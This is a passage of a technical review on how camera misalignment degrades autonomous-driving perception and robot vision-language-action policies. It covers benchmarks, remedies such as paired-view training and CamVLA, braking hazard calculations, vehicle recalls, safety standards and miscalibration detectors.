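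The path error is a weak measure in general. AD-MLP, a simple model that uses data such as the car's own speed but no camera images, had an error of 0.29 m, lower than that of every model in the table. On most recorded drives, continuing at the current speed and direction is a good guess, so a model can score well while using little information about the road. (The paper also lists BEV-Planner as using no images, but its results change when the cameras move, so that label may be wrong.) The models also never steer the car in this test, so small errors can't build up as they could on a road.

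A large increase in path error still shows that a model uses its cameras, because moving them would otherwise have no effect. A small increase is harder to interpret. Raising the cameras by 1 m hardly changed VAD's path error but more than doubled its collision rate, from 0.22% to 0.47%. The smallest rotation in the benchmark is 5°, ten times the commonly cited drift, so the benchmark does not test how the models respond when a bracket slips by half a degree.

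## Robots whose control policies act on camera images

An error of two centimetres rarely matters on a road, but it can make a gripper close beside an object instead of around it.

### Why the action changes when only the camera has moved

Most vision-language-action (VLA) policies output movements in the coordinates of the robot's base, such as 5 cm forward and 2 cm to the left. The image shows the scene from the camera's viewpoint, so the policy also needs the rotation between camera and base, which is not among its inputs. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Free Cameras*, argue that a policy trained from one view encodes this rotation in its network weights, so it would still use the old rotation after somebody moves the camera.

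If a camera moves 15° around the robot's base, a policy that still converts image directions into arm movements as it did before sends the gripper 15° off course. When the gripper has travelled 20 cm towards an object that was 20 cm away, it is 5.2 cm from the object. A 5° camera movement produces a miss of 1.7 cm. In Li and colleagues' simulation, the policy π0, trained from a single view, succeeded in 65.3% of attempts from that view but only 6.3% after a 15° rotation, although the whole scene remained visible.

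The arm's joint sensors still report the correct hand position, but policies may hardly use it. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) completely corrupted the hand position supplied to OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA policy, and the policy's success rate on one group of tasks stayed at 97%. The policy apparently located the arm in the image. When they added 2 cm of noise to the motor controller's own position estimate, which makes the arm move wrongly, the success rate fell from 96% to 47%.

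### Cameras on the robot and cameras beside it

Most benchmarks move a scene camera, which stands beside the robot and films the workspace. Onboard cameras are mounted on the robot's wrist, head or body. If a head or chest camera is rigidly attached to the same body as the arm, a slipped mount changes the rotation between the camera and the arm base, just as moving a scene camera does. Scene-camera results should apply reasonably well to this case if the distances and angles are similar.

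The benefits of training on scene-camera movements carry over poorly to wrist cameras. A wrist camera moves with the gripper and films objects from close up, so if its mount slips, every object in the image is displaced relative to the gripper for the rest of the task. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with OFT-Plus, a version trained further on disturbances that include scene-camera movements. With the scene camera in new positions, OFT-Plus succeeded in 78.7% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 59.0%. With the wrist camera displaced, OFT-Plus succeeded in 72.3% and OpenVLA-OFT in 73.0%, so the extra training gave no benefit.

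In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference with GeoAwareVLA, a policy that extracts 3D features from its images. On long tasks, GeoAwareVLA succeeded in 82.9% of attempts when the scene camera moved, but in only 5.2% when the wrist camera moved. They suspect that the policy had learned to relate its 3D features to the wrist camera.

### How large the benchmark movements are

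The standard test, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), adds seven kinds of disturbance to LIBERO, a collection of 40 simulated tabletop tasks. A robot arm performs the tasks with one scene camera and one wrist camera. *DIVA* (2026) reports that the test has 10,030 variants, of which 1,599 change the scene camera. The camera moves nearer or farther in 313 of these, moves over a sphere around the workspace in 992, and points in a different direction in 294.

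*See What Matters* (2026) reports that the difficulty levels of LIBERO-Plus, from 1 to 5, depend on how many of four existing policies completed the task, not on how far the camera moved. One camera movement of known size in the benchmark is a 15° rise in elevation. If the camera is 1 m from the centre of the workspace, this moves it 26 cm along its arc, which represents a new camera position rather than a knock.

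LIBERO-RIG defines its five levels by size. The table gives the ranges and the average success of eight policies over all five levels. These policies succeeded in 93.2% of attempts when everything was in its usual place.

| Camera movement | Smallest level | Largest level | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera turns in place | 2° | 25° | 60.9% |
| Scene camera moves around the workspace | 5° of arc | 50° of arc, up to 1.6 times the distance | 51.2% |
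| Wrist camera turns and slides | 1° and 2 mm | 15° and 30 mm | 76.6% |

Only the smallest turn of the scene camera and the smallest wrist movement resemble a loose bracket. Even a five-degree arc around the workspace moves a camera 1 m away by about 9 cm, roughly as far as bumping its tripod would. At the smallest level, success averaged over all eleven kinds of hardware fault was 91.4%, a loss of less than two percentage points. Some of these faults don't involve a camera, so the loss from camera movement alone could be larger. At the middle level, moving the scene camera around the workspace reduced success to 44.8%.

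Results on LIBERO-Plus have improved since 2025, when OpenVLA succeeded in 0.8% of the camera variants and OpenVLA-OFT in 56.4%. In May, *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) reported 69.7% for a policy that expresses movements in a local coordinate frame derived from the current observation. A high overall score does not always mean a high score with moved cameras. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported the best total in its comparison, 87.8%, but only 60.9% on the camera variants, 14.9 points behind the best competitor.

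### Training a policy to act alike on paired views

In an August 2026 study, Huang and colleagues trained a policy to choose the same action from different views of the same moment. They reset the simulator to stored moments from 2,000 LIBERO demonstrations and rendered each moment twice, once from the usual scene camera and once from a moved one. This produced 338,575 pairs of images, with the same instruction, joint states and correct action for both images in a pair.

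They fine-tuned π0.5, a successor to π0 that generates actions by flow matching. It starts with random numbers and changes them step by step into a run of ten movements. At each step, the network calculates a velocity, meaning the direction and amount of the next change. If u is the correct velocity, v₀ the network's velocity for the usual view and vₚ its velocity for the moved view, the training error is

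½ (‖v₀ − u‖² + ‖vₚ − u‖²) + λ ‖vₚ − v₀‖²

The first part is ordinary training on both images. The second part, the pairing term, penalises any difference between the two velocities. Ordinary training already discourages such differences indirectly, because both views have the same target. With λ = 0.1, the pairing term makes the penalty on these differences about 2.8 times as large. In use, the policy needs only one image and no camera pose.

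The policies were trained and tested without the wrist camera's image, because an unperturbed wrist view could hide the effect of moving the scene camera. The table shows success on LIBERO with the usual camera and on the camera variants of LIBERO-Plus.

| Training | Usual camera | All moved cameras | Distance | Position | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual view only | 91.1% | 16.8% | 1.1% | 13.2% | 45.7% |
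| Public LIBERO-Plus camera data | 78.7% | 74.7% | 68.4% | 75.7% | 78.2% |
| Paired views, no pairing term | 93.6% | 79.8% | 72.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Paired views with pairing term | 94.2% | 87.2% | 81.9% | 87.9% | 90.6% |

Most of the improvement came from training on more views. The paired images alone raised the success rate with moved cameras by 63 percentage points, and the pairing term added another 7.4. The gain from the term is reliable, since the worst of three training runs with it (86.9%) beat the best of three without it (80.7%). When the term compared images from different moments instead of matching images, success fell to 25.8%, so the benefit depends on correct pairs.

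The drop to 16.8% probably overstates what would happen to a robot with a working wrist camera. The training views also came from the same range of camera poses as the test, so Huang and colleagues excluded some poses from training to check whether the method works beyond that range. The pairing term still helped at more extreme distances, orientations and horizontal positions. But after training with cameras raised by 8°, the policy with the term did worse at 15° than the one without it. Success with the usual camera also fell in both training runs of this experiment.

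They then tested a real arm on three tasks: putting a battery in a box, closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand. Three synchronised cameras recorded 70 demonstrations of each task. Ordinary training on these views succeeded in 48 of 90 attempts (53.3%) from three new camera placements, and adding the pairing term raised this to 67 (74.4%). The two methods scored 80 and 79 out of 90 from the training placements. Both policies had trained on several views, so the increase at the new placements shows the benefit of the pairing term.

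The largest gain was at the highest camera placement, where successes rose from 11 to 20 out of 30. The headphones remained difficult, with 14 successes in 30 attempts from new placements, up from 5. Their thin band was partly hidden from some views, and a training rule cannot restore information that is missing from the image. Small errors in the gripper's angle also caused it to miss.

### What other remedies need

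AnyCamVLA leaves the policy unchanged and gives it an image that appears to come from the camera used in training. A separate network renders this image from the robot's camera images, taking about 37 milliseconds for two views. The method requires the camera poses and intrinsics for both training and deployment. When the scene camera was moved by the largest amounts tested, AnyCamVLA raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO from 45.0% to 92.5%.

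Simpler ways of restoring the view worked less well. On long tasks, π0.5 averaged 88.6% with the full method, 81.1% with exact depth from the simulator, 49.0% without correction and 31.7% with a homography that treated the scene as flat at table height. The homography did worse than no correction, as one would expect with tall objects close to the camera.

CamVLA, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no camera pose in use. It predicts the movement in the camera's coordinates, Δp_c, and separately estimates the rotation R between camera and base. The movement in the base's coordinates is then

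Δp_b = R Δp_c

This formula omits the camera's position because a movement is the difference between two points, and shifting the camera changes the coordinates of both points equally. An error in the camera's estimated position therefore does not affect the arm's movement.

One of the few real-robot tests with fairly small camera movements used a policy trained on five camera views of five household tasks. Three of the cameras were then moved around the robot's base, and the policy received no information about the change.

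| Camera movement around the base | 0° | 5° | 10° | 15° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 63.3% | 53.3% | 39.3% | 16.0% |
| π0 with CamVLA | 79.0% | 68.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 64.7% | 52.0% | 35.7% | 14.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 with CamVLA | 80.7% | 72.3% | 53.0% | 33.0% |

π0 did better with CamVLA than without it at every camera angle, but it was already about 16 points better before the camera moved. When the camera rotated by 5°, π0 lost 10 points without CamVLA and 11 with it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CamVLA improves the policy, but weaker evidence that it protects against small camera movements. At 5°, CamVLA's estimate of the rotation was also wrong by 4.7° on average, about the same error as if it had assumed the camera hadn't moved.

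*G³VLA* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy each camera's intrinsics and pose, which determine the direction each part of an image represents and how the views relate. After training on 16 scene-camera views, the policy's success rate from eight new views was 87.0%, compared with 80.6% for the same base policy without this information. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, calibration errors of up to 1 cm and 1°, combined with small errors in the intrinsics, reduced success by only 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Random calibration values reduced it from 87.0% to 79.2%, below the 84.6% of the policy that uses no calibration.

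Shifting and rotating flat training images takes fewer resources. In STRONG-VLA, Xie and colleagues train first on increasingly distorted images and instructions, then on clean ones. This raised π0's success rate from 74.6% to 93.0% on shifted images and from 73.3% to 94.5% on rotated ones. RobustVLA, an earlier method that trains on all distortions at once, scored almost as high, at 92.7% and 94.4%. Shifting a flat image produces no parallax, so these scores may not hold for a camera that changes position.

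| Remedy | Camera information needed in use | Main training requirement | After an unnoticed knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing term | None | Simultaneous images from several cameras | Can respond to the new view |
| AnyCamVLA | Poses and intrinsics | Images from many views, without robot actions | Renders from the wrong pose |
| CamVLA | None | Demonstrations from several calibrated views | Estimates the new rotation |
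| G³VLA | Poses and intrinsics | Demonstrations with calibration | Uses the outdated pose |
| STRONG-VLA | None | Distorted copies of existing images | Can respond to the new view |

AnyCamVLA and G³VLA suit robots whose operators have deliberately moved and recalibrated the camera. If the camera slips while the robot is working, they also need a way to detect the slip and measure the new pose.

### Wrist cameras

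Heo and colleagues report that a wrist-camera shift of 3 cm can halve a policy's success rate. On long LIBERO tasks, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 40.8% of attempts at the smallest of three levels of wrist-camera movement and 5.2% at the largest. Fine-tuning on additional wrist views raised these success rates to 84.0% and 81.2%, and AnyCamVLA raised them to 91.8% and 84.4%.

In *WARP-VLA*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) correct for a displaced wrist camera without needing to know its pose. Their adapter sits between the image encoder and the rest of the policy, and converts features from the displaced camera into those the camera would have produced in its usual position. It estimates the displacement by comparing the current features with an average from the usual view. They trained it with the camera displaced by up to 6 cm and tilted by up to 10°. The adapter raised π0.5's average success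 rate with displaced wrist cameras from 39.2% to 78.3%, without further training of the policy.

These results depend heavily on how far the camera moves and which tasks are tested. In LIBERO-RIG, which includes smaller wrist-camera movements and easier tasks, π0.5 averaged 67.4% when the wrist camera moved. That was still the lowest of the eight policies, even though π0.5 had the highest average over all faults. A policy can be robust in general and still depend strongly on one camera. NORA, the weakest policy overall, did equally well whether or not the wrist camera moved, probably because it makes little or no use of that camera.

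### Drones, legged robots and movement between frames

None of these experiments used a drone or a legged robot, so their measured losses should not be applied to either. Huang and colleagues exclude moving cameras and mobile robots from their conclusions. Heo and colleagues and Li and colleagues each demonstrate robot arms working with moving hand-held cameras, but give no success rates. In Heo and colleagues' demonstration, software calculated the moving camera's pose from markers on the table.

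The errors to expect follow from the geometry. When a walking robot's body pitches by 2°, a rigidly mounted camera and an arm on the same body pitch with it, so the conversion from image to arm movement remains correct. But a controller that judges the slope of the ground from the image must account for the 2°. Drones tilt to accelerate, and a 10° pitch would shift the view of the example driving camera by 176 pixels. Training data from normal flights would include such tilts, but not the constant extra angle of a slipped mount.

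Camera movement between frames causes a different problem for systems that learn actions by comparing successive images. *WING* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses it in training robot policies on videos from cameras worn by people. Every turn of the head shifts the entire image, and a network may treat this shift as part of the hand's action. The method tracks points in the background, estimates a single image-wide movement from them and subtracts it. If the background moves 12 pixels to the left and a cup moves 20, the remaining 8 pixels count as the cup's own movement.

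If the wearer also steps sideways, some parallax remains after the subtraction. The method addresses camera movement in the training videos, but it has not been shown to let a robot act reliably while its own camera shakes.

### When feedback corrects an error and when it compounds it

A policy repeatedly takes new images and can use them to correct earlier mistakes. Suppose it sees the gap between gripper and object correctly and moves by a fraction k of that gap at each step, but in a direction that is wrong by an angle φ. After one step, the remaining gap is the old one multiplied by

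√(1 − 2k·cos φ + k²)

With k = 0.5 and φ = 15°, each step leaves 53% of the gap, compared with 50% when the gripper moves in the correct direction. After five steps, a 20 cm gap shrinks to 0.9 cm instead of 0.6 cm. The gripper still reaches its target, but slightly more slowly.

Feedback from new images can't correct the error caused by a tilted camera, because every image contains the same error. If a wrist camera has tilted by 5°, an object 10 cm away appears to be 0.9 cm from its true position. A policy that moves the gripper until the object reaches its usual place in the image will stop 0.9 cm off target.

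The policy also has to use new images often enough to correct the arm's course. Li and colleagues' real robot arm made 20 movements over two seconds before using a new image. If the arm travels 10 cm in that time in a direction 15° off the intended one, it ends up 2.6 cm off course and may already have knocked the object over.

In simulation, Li and colleagues gave CamVLA the correct camera rotation plus a new random error at each planning step. Errors of 5° reduced success only from 64.0% to 58.7%. Random errors partly cancel, so this result applies better to a fluctuating estimate of the rotation than to a camera bracket that has slipped in one direction. Cui and colleagues tested constant errors by rotating every commanded movement by 2 to 25° about the vertical axis. Average success fell from 93.2% to 68.2%, though most of these angles were larger than 5°.

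This fault barely affected one policy, X-VLA, which scored 96.8% compared with 97.6% normally. X-VLA outputs a target pose for the hand, while many other policies output a change from the current pose. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining distance, whereas errors in successive changes can add up. But a fixed target helps only if it is in the right place. When the scene camera moved to new positions, X-VLA succeeded in 29.5% of attempts.

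Errors can also compound because an early mistake leads to situations that the demonstrations never showed. A gripper that pushes a cup aside must then pick it up from an unfamiliar position, with the camera still in the wrong place. Xie and colleagues describe these accumulating errors as a particular problem in long tasks. After the hardware changed, all eight policies in LIBERO-RIG did worse on long tasks than on the other task groups. This result only partly supports that explanation, because longer tasks offer more chances to fail even when the camera is correctly placed.

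## From perception error to physical hazard

A car's software can misjudge a distance by ten metres on an empty road without consequence. The error becomes a hazard when it causes the software to brake or steer, or prevents it from doing so.

### From a tilted camera to a collision

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. After the software triggers an emergency stop, the brakes take half a second to act, and the car covers 10 m in that time. The brakes then slow the car by 8 m/s every second, so it needs another 25 m to stop, or 35 m in total. To leave a 5 m margin, the software triggers the stop when it calculates that the vehicle is 40 m away.

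The camera, 1.5 m above a flat road, has slipped on its bracket and points 0.5° too low. The software still uses the stored pitch, and it calculates distance from the point where the other vehicle's tyres touch the road. The error then leads to a collision in four steps:

1. When the vehicle is 40 m away, the software calculates 52 m and doesn't brake.
2. The calculated distance reaches 40 m when the true distance is only 32.4 m.
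3. The car covers 10 m before the brakes act, which leaves 22.4 m for a stop that needs 25 m.
4. The car hits the vehicle at 6.4 m/s, or 23 km/h.

At 18 m/s, the same car would stop about 3 m short of the vehicle instead of almost 11 m. The driver would notice that the car braked late and hard but would have no particular reason to suspect the camera.

If the camera points 0.5° too high, the car brakes too early, at 52 m instead of 40 m. A yaw error can make the car brake unnecessarily. With a yaw error of 1°, a vehicle parked 50 m away and 0.6 m outside the lane can appear to be inside it. If the car brakes suddenly in response, the car behind could rear-end it.

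The same pitch error can make a car brake early or late, depending on how its software calculates the time to collision, which many systems use to decide when to brake. At a true distance of 50 m and a speed of 20 m/s, this time is 2.5 seconds. If the camera is tilted 0.5° too low, the calculated distance is 71 m. Software that divides this distance by the car's own speed gets 3.5 seconds and brakes late. Software that estimates the closing speed from successive camera distances gets 1.8 seconds and brakes early, because the calculated distance falls about twice as fast as the true one. A third method uses how quickly the vehicle ahead grows in the image. It needs no stored pitch, so the tilt hardly affects it.

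### Why averaging over frames doesn't remove an offset

Averaging over N frames reduces the spread of independent random errors by a factor of √N but does not reduce a constant error. Suppose the camera has a constant pitch error of 0.5°, and vibration adds a random error with a spread of 0.5° in each frame. After 25 frames, the random part of the average has a spread of only 0.1°, but the constant part is still 0.5°. If the software treats all errors as random, it will estimate the error of the average at about 0.1°.

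Even random pointing errors can bias the distance estimate if the software averages distances instead of angles. If a camera points 0.5° too high in one frame and 0.5° too low in the next, a vehicle at 50 m appears to be at 39 m and then 71 m, which average to 55 m. Averaging the two angles before calculating the distance gives the correct 50 m.

### One camera, several functions

Ford's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-334* lists five functions that one misaligned windscreen camera can degrade or disable: collision warning and braking, adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, driver alert and automatic high beams. Because these functions share the camera, they can't be used to check one another for this error. If the camera has turned to the right, the lane markings and the vehicles between them all appear too far left, so the scene still looks consistent.

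A second sensor helps if it measures the same quantity without depending on the camera's pose. Radar uses the reflection of a radio signal to measure distance, so it would still give 50 m when the tilted camera gives 71 m. A second camera in the same housing would tilt with the first and make the same error.

The system also has to respond sensibly to the disagreement. Averaging the two distances gives about 60 m, which is still too far. Using the shorter distance prevents late braking in this case, but it would cause early braking if the camera pointed too high. Possenti and colleagues note that combining sensors can hide a degraded sensor without identifying it. Software can detect an error by comparing two measurements, but identifying the source requires a third measurement or other evidence, such as the height of the horizon in the image.

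### How large an angle error a car can tolerate

Engineers can work backwards from an acceptable position error to an acceptable angle. To keep the sideways error below 0.5 m at a distance of 60 m, the yaw error has to stay below

arctan(0.5/60) ≈ 0.48°

In the example camera, this angle shifts the scene by about 8 pixels. Half a metre is a reasonable limit on position error when assigning vehicles to lanes, because a car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of free space on each side. An error of 0.5 m still leaves it in the correct lane.

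The full 0.48° is available for camera misalignment only if there are no other errors. If the detector misplaces vehicles by up to 0.3 m, only 0.2 m remains for the camera, and the limit falls to 0.19°. That limit must cover both the error left after factory calibration and any later movement.

Pitch has a tighter limit if the software uses the road surface to calculate distance. For a camera 1.5 m above the road, the table gives the yaw error that makes a vehicle appear displaced by 0.5 m and the pitch error that makes it appear 10% too far away.

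| Distance | Yaw limit for 0.5 m sideways | Pitch limit for 10% in distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.95° | 0.26° |
| 60 m | 0.48° | 0.13° |
| 100 m | 0.29° | 0.08° |

At 60 m, the pitch limit is about a quarter of the yaw limit. If a car's nose dips by 1° under braking, the change is many times the pitch limit, even if the camera is firmly attached. A system that uses this method therefore has to keep estimating the camera's angle to the road while driving, or check the result against another measurement.

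### Tests in which the software steers

Errors can build up when the software steers, which tests on recorded images can't show. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) tested both with recorded images and with the software steering. They collected 38 kinds of image disturbance from 20 publications and tried 32 of them on two driver-assistance systems: SegFormer, which labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on, and DAVE-2, which turns an image directly into steering and throttle commands.

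The SegFormer tests did not include shifted or scaled images because the correct labels would have had to be distorted in the same way. The evidence on displaced images therefore comes only from DAVE-2. It drove ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with every disturbance at five strengths, for a total of 50 drives per disturbance in each simulator.

| Disturbance | Udacity: completed | Udacity: left the road / too slow | Donkey Car: completed | Donkey Car: left the road / too slow |
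|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 / 0 | 100% | 0 / 0 |
| Shifted image | 20% | 29 / 11 | 64% | 18 / 0 |
| Scaled image | 70% | 5 / 10 | 46% | 15 / 12 |
| Motion blur | 84% | 0 / 8 | 94% | 3 / 0 |

Shifting the image was the most harmful disturbance in Udacity. It also made the completed drives less steady. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured how fast the car's distance from the lane centre changed, relative to the lane width. This rate rose from 2.8% to 22.2% in Udacity and from 2.5% to 11.4% in Donkey Car.

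Shifting an image resembles a small camera yaw or pitch near the centre of the frame, so these results suggest that a lasting camera offset could make such a system leave the road, but they don't show how large the offset would have to be. Lambertenghi and colleagues chose the strengths by eye, increasing each disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene and setting the maximum just below that level. They also excluded rotated images because large angles turn the road upside down, although a roll of a few degrees would not.

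The most harmful disturbance also differed between the two simulators, with scaling worse than shifting in Donkey Car. DAVE-2 was trained separately for each simulator, and it drove less steadily in Udacity under most disturbances. The paper doesn't explain why successful drives with shifted images averaged 324 seconds in Udacity when the time limit was 200 seconds, so the shares of completed drives are more useful than the times.

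Further training on disturbed images helped both systems in simulated bad weather. DAVE-2's success rate in rain rose from 42% to 78%. Lambertenghi and colleagues did not test whether the same training helps when the camera has moved.

### Recalls over misaligned cameras

In July 2023 Tesla recalled 1,337 model-year 2023 cars because their forward-facing cameras could have the wrong pitch. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-489* (2023), the misalignment could make automatic emergency braking, collision warning and lane keeping unavailable without alerting the driver. Tesla estimated that 80% of the cars had the defect. It had received 83 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, and it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths.

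In this recall, the hazard the report describes is that functions are absent while the driver still relies on them, whereas the car in the braking example calculates a wrong distance and brakes late. Autoblog's *Tesla recalls Model S, X and Y for misaligned cameras* (2023) pointed out that Tesla's system depended on cameras, without radar or LiDAR as a backup.

Tesla identified affected cars from manufacturing records and from pitch angles measured on board, according to *Forward-Facing Camera Pitch Adjustment*, its page for owners. Inspecting a car and correcting the angle took less than 20 minutes. Tesla also narrowed the range of pitch angles the factory allows and added an inspection before delivery. It published neither the old range nor the new one, so the recall can't be used to work out how large a pitch error was enough to disable the functions.

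Ford has recalled Mustangs twice for a similar reason. The May 2020 recall covered 24 cars, according to *Front facing camera improperly calibrated*, a copy of the regulator's record. An incorrect tooling set-up at the assembly plant led to the second recall, in 2022. Ford's report on the 2022 recall states that warning lights may come on when the functions shut down, so a driver had a better chance of noticing than in the Tesla case. Ford knew of no accidents or injuries related to either Mustang recall, according to *2020 Ford Mustang Recall Alert* and Ford Authority's *2022 Ford Mustang Recalled Over Misaligned Front Camera Issue* (2022).

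| Recall | Defect | Cars recalled | Cars repaired | Known crashes or injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Mustang, 2020 | Camera misaligned with the car | 24 | 23 | None |
| Ford Mustang, 2022 | Camera misaligned by factory tooling | 32 | 30 | None |
| Tesla Model S, X and Y, 2023 | Camera pitch out of specification | 1,337 | 1,161 | None |

The repair figure for the 2022 Mustang comes from *Recall Annual Report 22V334* (2026) by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The Tesla figure comes from Tesla's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V-489* (2025). At the time of that report, 176 of the recalled Teslas had not yet been repaired.

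The absence of known crashes is only weak evidence that a misaligned camera is harmless. The three recalls cover fewer than 1,400 cars, and a car rarely needs emergency braking. A crash can also knock the camera out of place, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether it was already misaligned. All three recalls involve cars that left the factory with the fault, so they provide no evidence about how often cameras drift in use.

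### Which safety standard covers a shifted mount

The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards in automated driving caused by malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. A second standard, ISO 21448 (safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF), covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned but the system isn't good enough for the situation.

ISO 26262 defines a fault as an abnormal condition, an error as a difference between a calculated value and the correct one, and a failure as the loss of an intended behaviour. In the braking example, the fault is the slipped camera with its outdated stored pose, the error is the calculated distance of 52 m instead of 40 m, and the failure is the missing brake command at 40 m.

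Possenti and colleagues assign calibration faults to ISO 26262. These include a mount that has shifted and stayed in its new position, because the stored extrinsics no longer match the camera's pose. They assign environmental interference, which includes a mount that is still shaking, to ISO 21448, so a single loose bracket can fall under both standards.

A heavy load in the boot or hard braking tilts a car's camera even when every part works as designed. If the detector can't cope with that tilt, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, and engineers have to show that the detector performs well enough across the whole range of body movement the car will experience. A slipped mount, by contrast, is a fault, so they need a way to detect it and respond safely.

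Vehicle rules mostly specify how a system must perform and when it must warn the driver. UN Regulation No. 152, which covers emergency braking in cars, requires a warning when the system detects a failure, and gives sensor misalignment as an example. The US standard for emergency braking, FMVSS 127, adopted in 2024, also requires the system to monitor itself for malfunctions and alert the driver. Neither sets a maximum angle for camera misalignment, and a warning rule helps only if the car can detect the misalignment.

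In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European aviation regulator EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to verify that it is stable and robust across them. A developer of a runway detector would therefore have to decide how far the camera may move and produce evidence for that range. Durand and colleagues designed their proofs to provide such evidence, although they succeeded for few of their runway images. The US regulator, the FAA, also published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024, but it sets out principles and planned work rather than test limits.

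### Detecting that a camera has moved

Cars already in use detect some misaligned cameras and warn the driver. Stellantis (2026) describes Jeeps that store the fault code "Front Camera-Wrong Mounting Position", show a service message and switch off adaptive cruise control and the lane functions. An earlier bulletin, Stellantis (2022), covers cars with a new windscreen. It lists separate codes for a missing calibration and for incorrect mounting, and tells technicians to check that the camera sits properly in its bracket.

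Neither bulletin gives the angle that triggers the code. Research detectors have published limits. Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025), in *Cal or No Cal?*, use a neural network to decide whether a camera and a LiDAR are still aligned, in three steps:

1. The stored extrinsics project the LiDAR points into the camera image, which gives a sparse picture of distances.
2. Two small networks convert the image and the distance picture into features. In training, features at the same place had to be similar when the calibration was correct and different when it was wrong.
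3. A third network compares the two sets of features and labels the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated.

The miscalibration detector was tested on 4,541 frames of recorded driving by introducing errors into the extrinsics. With rotation errors between 0.5° and 1° on each axis, it detected 98.0% of the miscalibrated frames and raised no false alarms. One check took 26.5 milliseconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels about half a metre. That was on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, so a car's computer would probably need longer.

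The 0.48° yaw tolerance lies just outside the tested range. In training, errors of up to 0.3° were labelled calibrated and errors of 0.5° or more were labelled miscalibrated, with none in between. Tahiraj and colleagues left this gap on purpose because nearly identical examples with opposite labels would interfere with training, and they accept that the detector may miss errors in the gap. The detector therefore can't reliably enforce a 0.48° limit. If other errors reduce the camera's share of the tolerance to 0.19°, the detector would classify camera errors between 0.19° and 0.3° as calibrated even though they exceed the limit.

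The zero false alarms also reflect an easy test. The calibrated frames had errors of at most 0.1° and 5 mm, well within the training tolerance of 0.3° and 2 cm. At ten frames a second, the test drive lasted only seven and a half minutes. Real miscalibration is rare, so a detector that checks every frame for months could produce more false alarms than correct ones even with a very low error rate. An earlier detector in the same comparison found almost every miscalibrated frame, but its scores imply that it also flagged about 27% of the calibrated ones.

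Errors in the intrinsics were harder to detect. When Tahiraj and colleagues changed the focal length and image centre by 3 to 10%, the detector caught 88% of the cases. The detector can't distinguish camera movement from LiDAR movement, and it would not respond if the whole car tilted, because both sensors would tilt together.

The older method by Levinson and Thrun has a lower limit, 0.25°, but can take up to a second to respond. A car at 20 m/s covers 20 m in that second, more than half its stopping distance in the braking example. This delay could keep the car from stopping in time if a stone has just knocked the camera sideways, though it makes no difference if the camera has drifted over several months.

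### Recalibration and stabilisation

After detecting a misalignment, a system can shut down functions, as the Jeeps do, or try to correct the stored extrinsics while driving. Tahiraj and colleagues list several obstacles to correction. Many methods need distinct edges or surfaces in view, or a particular driving manoeuvre, so they can't guarantee a result at a given moment. They are also less accurate than calibration in a workshop with printed targets. If the focal length is wrong, a program can change the camera's pose instead, replacing a correct value with a wrong one.

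A false alarm can trigger an unnecessary recalibration, which may leave the camera less accurate than before. Even a needed recalibration doesn't always bring the error within tolerance. The roadside method by Zhu and colleagues left an average error of 0.63° on one dataset, above the 0.48° tolerance. Levinson and Thrun tracked a slowly drifting rotation with an average error of 0.10°, which would meet the yaw limit at 60 m and just about meet the pitch limit.

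Tesla's service manual instructs technicians to start recalibration by deleting the stored camera calibration whenever a camera has moved from its original position, for example after a windscreen replacement. Otherwise the car could keep using values for the old position.

Fast vibration requires a correction in every frame. Jiang and colleagues write that methods based on keypoints (distinctive spots that a program can recognise in both cameras' images) are too slow for engine and road vibration. Keypoints are also inaccurate on rounded natural objects and often cluster in a small part of the picture. Their method recalculates the cameras' relative angles for each pair of images, so it doesn't have to predict where the cameras will point next.

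The evidence for the method's benefit is limited because the depth measurements come from cameras on a tripod, where there was little vibration to correct. Jiang and colleagues also compared the fast depth calculation with a slower program from the same company, so an error common to both would not show up. The method needs two overlapping views and can't detect a tilt of the whole rig.

Gimbals, optical stabilisers and software that warps each image to compensate for small rotations all counteract camera movement. They suit vibration because they respond to changes, which most detect with a motion sensor. If a camera slipped last week and has been still since, the sensor produces no signal of the slip, and the stabiliser holds the camera steady in the wrong direction.

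### A guarantee for every pose or a measurement of the actual one

Durand and colleagues argue that regulated industries need formal guarantees for foreseeable conditions, and that statistical tests provide weaker ones. Fleet size supports their position. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 0.1% of camera poses within the allowed range, and a million cars each have a slightly different fixed pose, spread evenly over that range. Averaged over random poses, the detector would work 99.9% of the time, but about a thousand cars would miss pedestrians on every drive.

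The alternative is to find out where the camera is actually pointing, as the methods of Tahiraj and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues do. If the car knows the camera's pose and corrects for it, the network doesn't have to withstand a wrong one. Neither group argues against guarantees, and Durand and colleagues don't argue against recalibration, so the disagreement is mainly about which of the two a safety case should rely on more. Safe Intelligence and NODAR, companies on opposite sides, both have a commercial interest in the answer.

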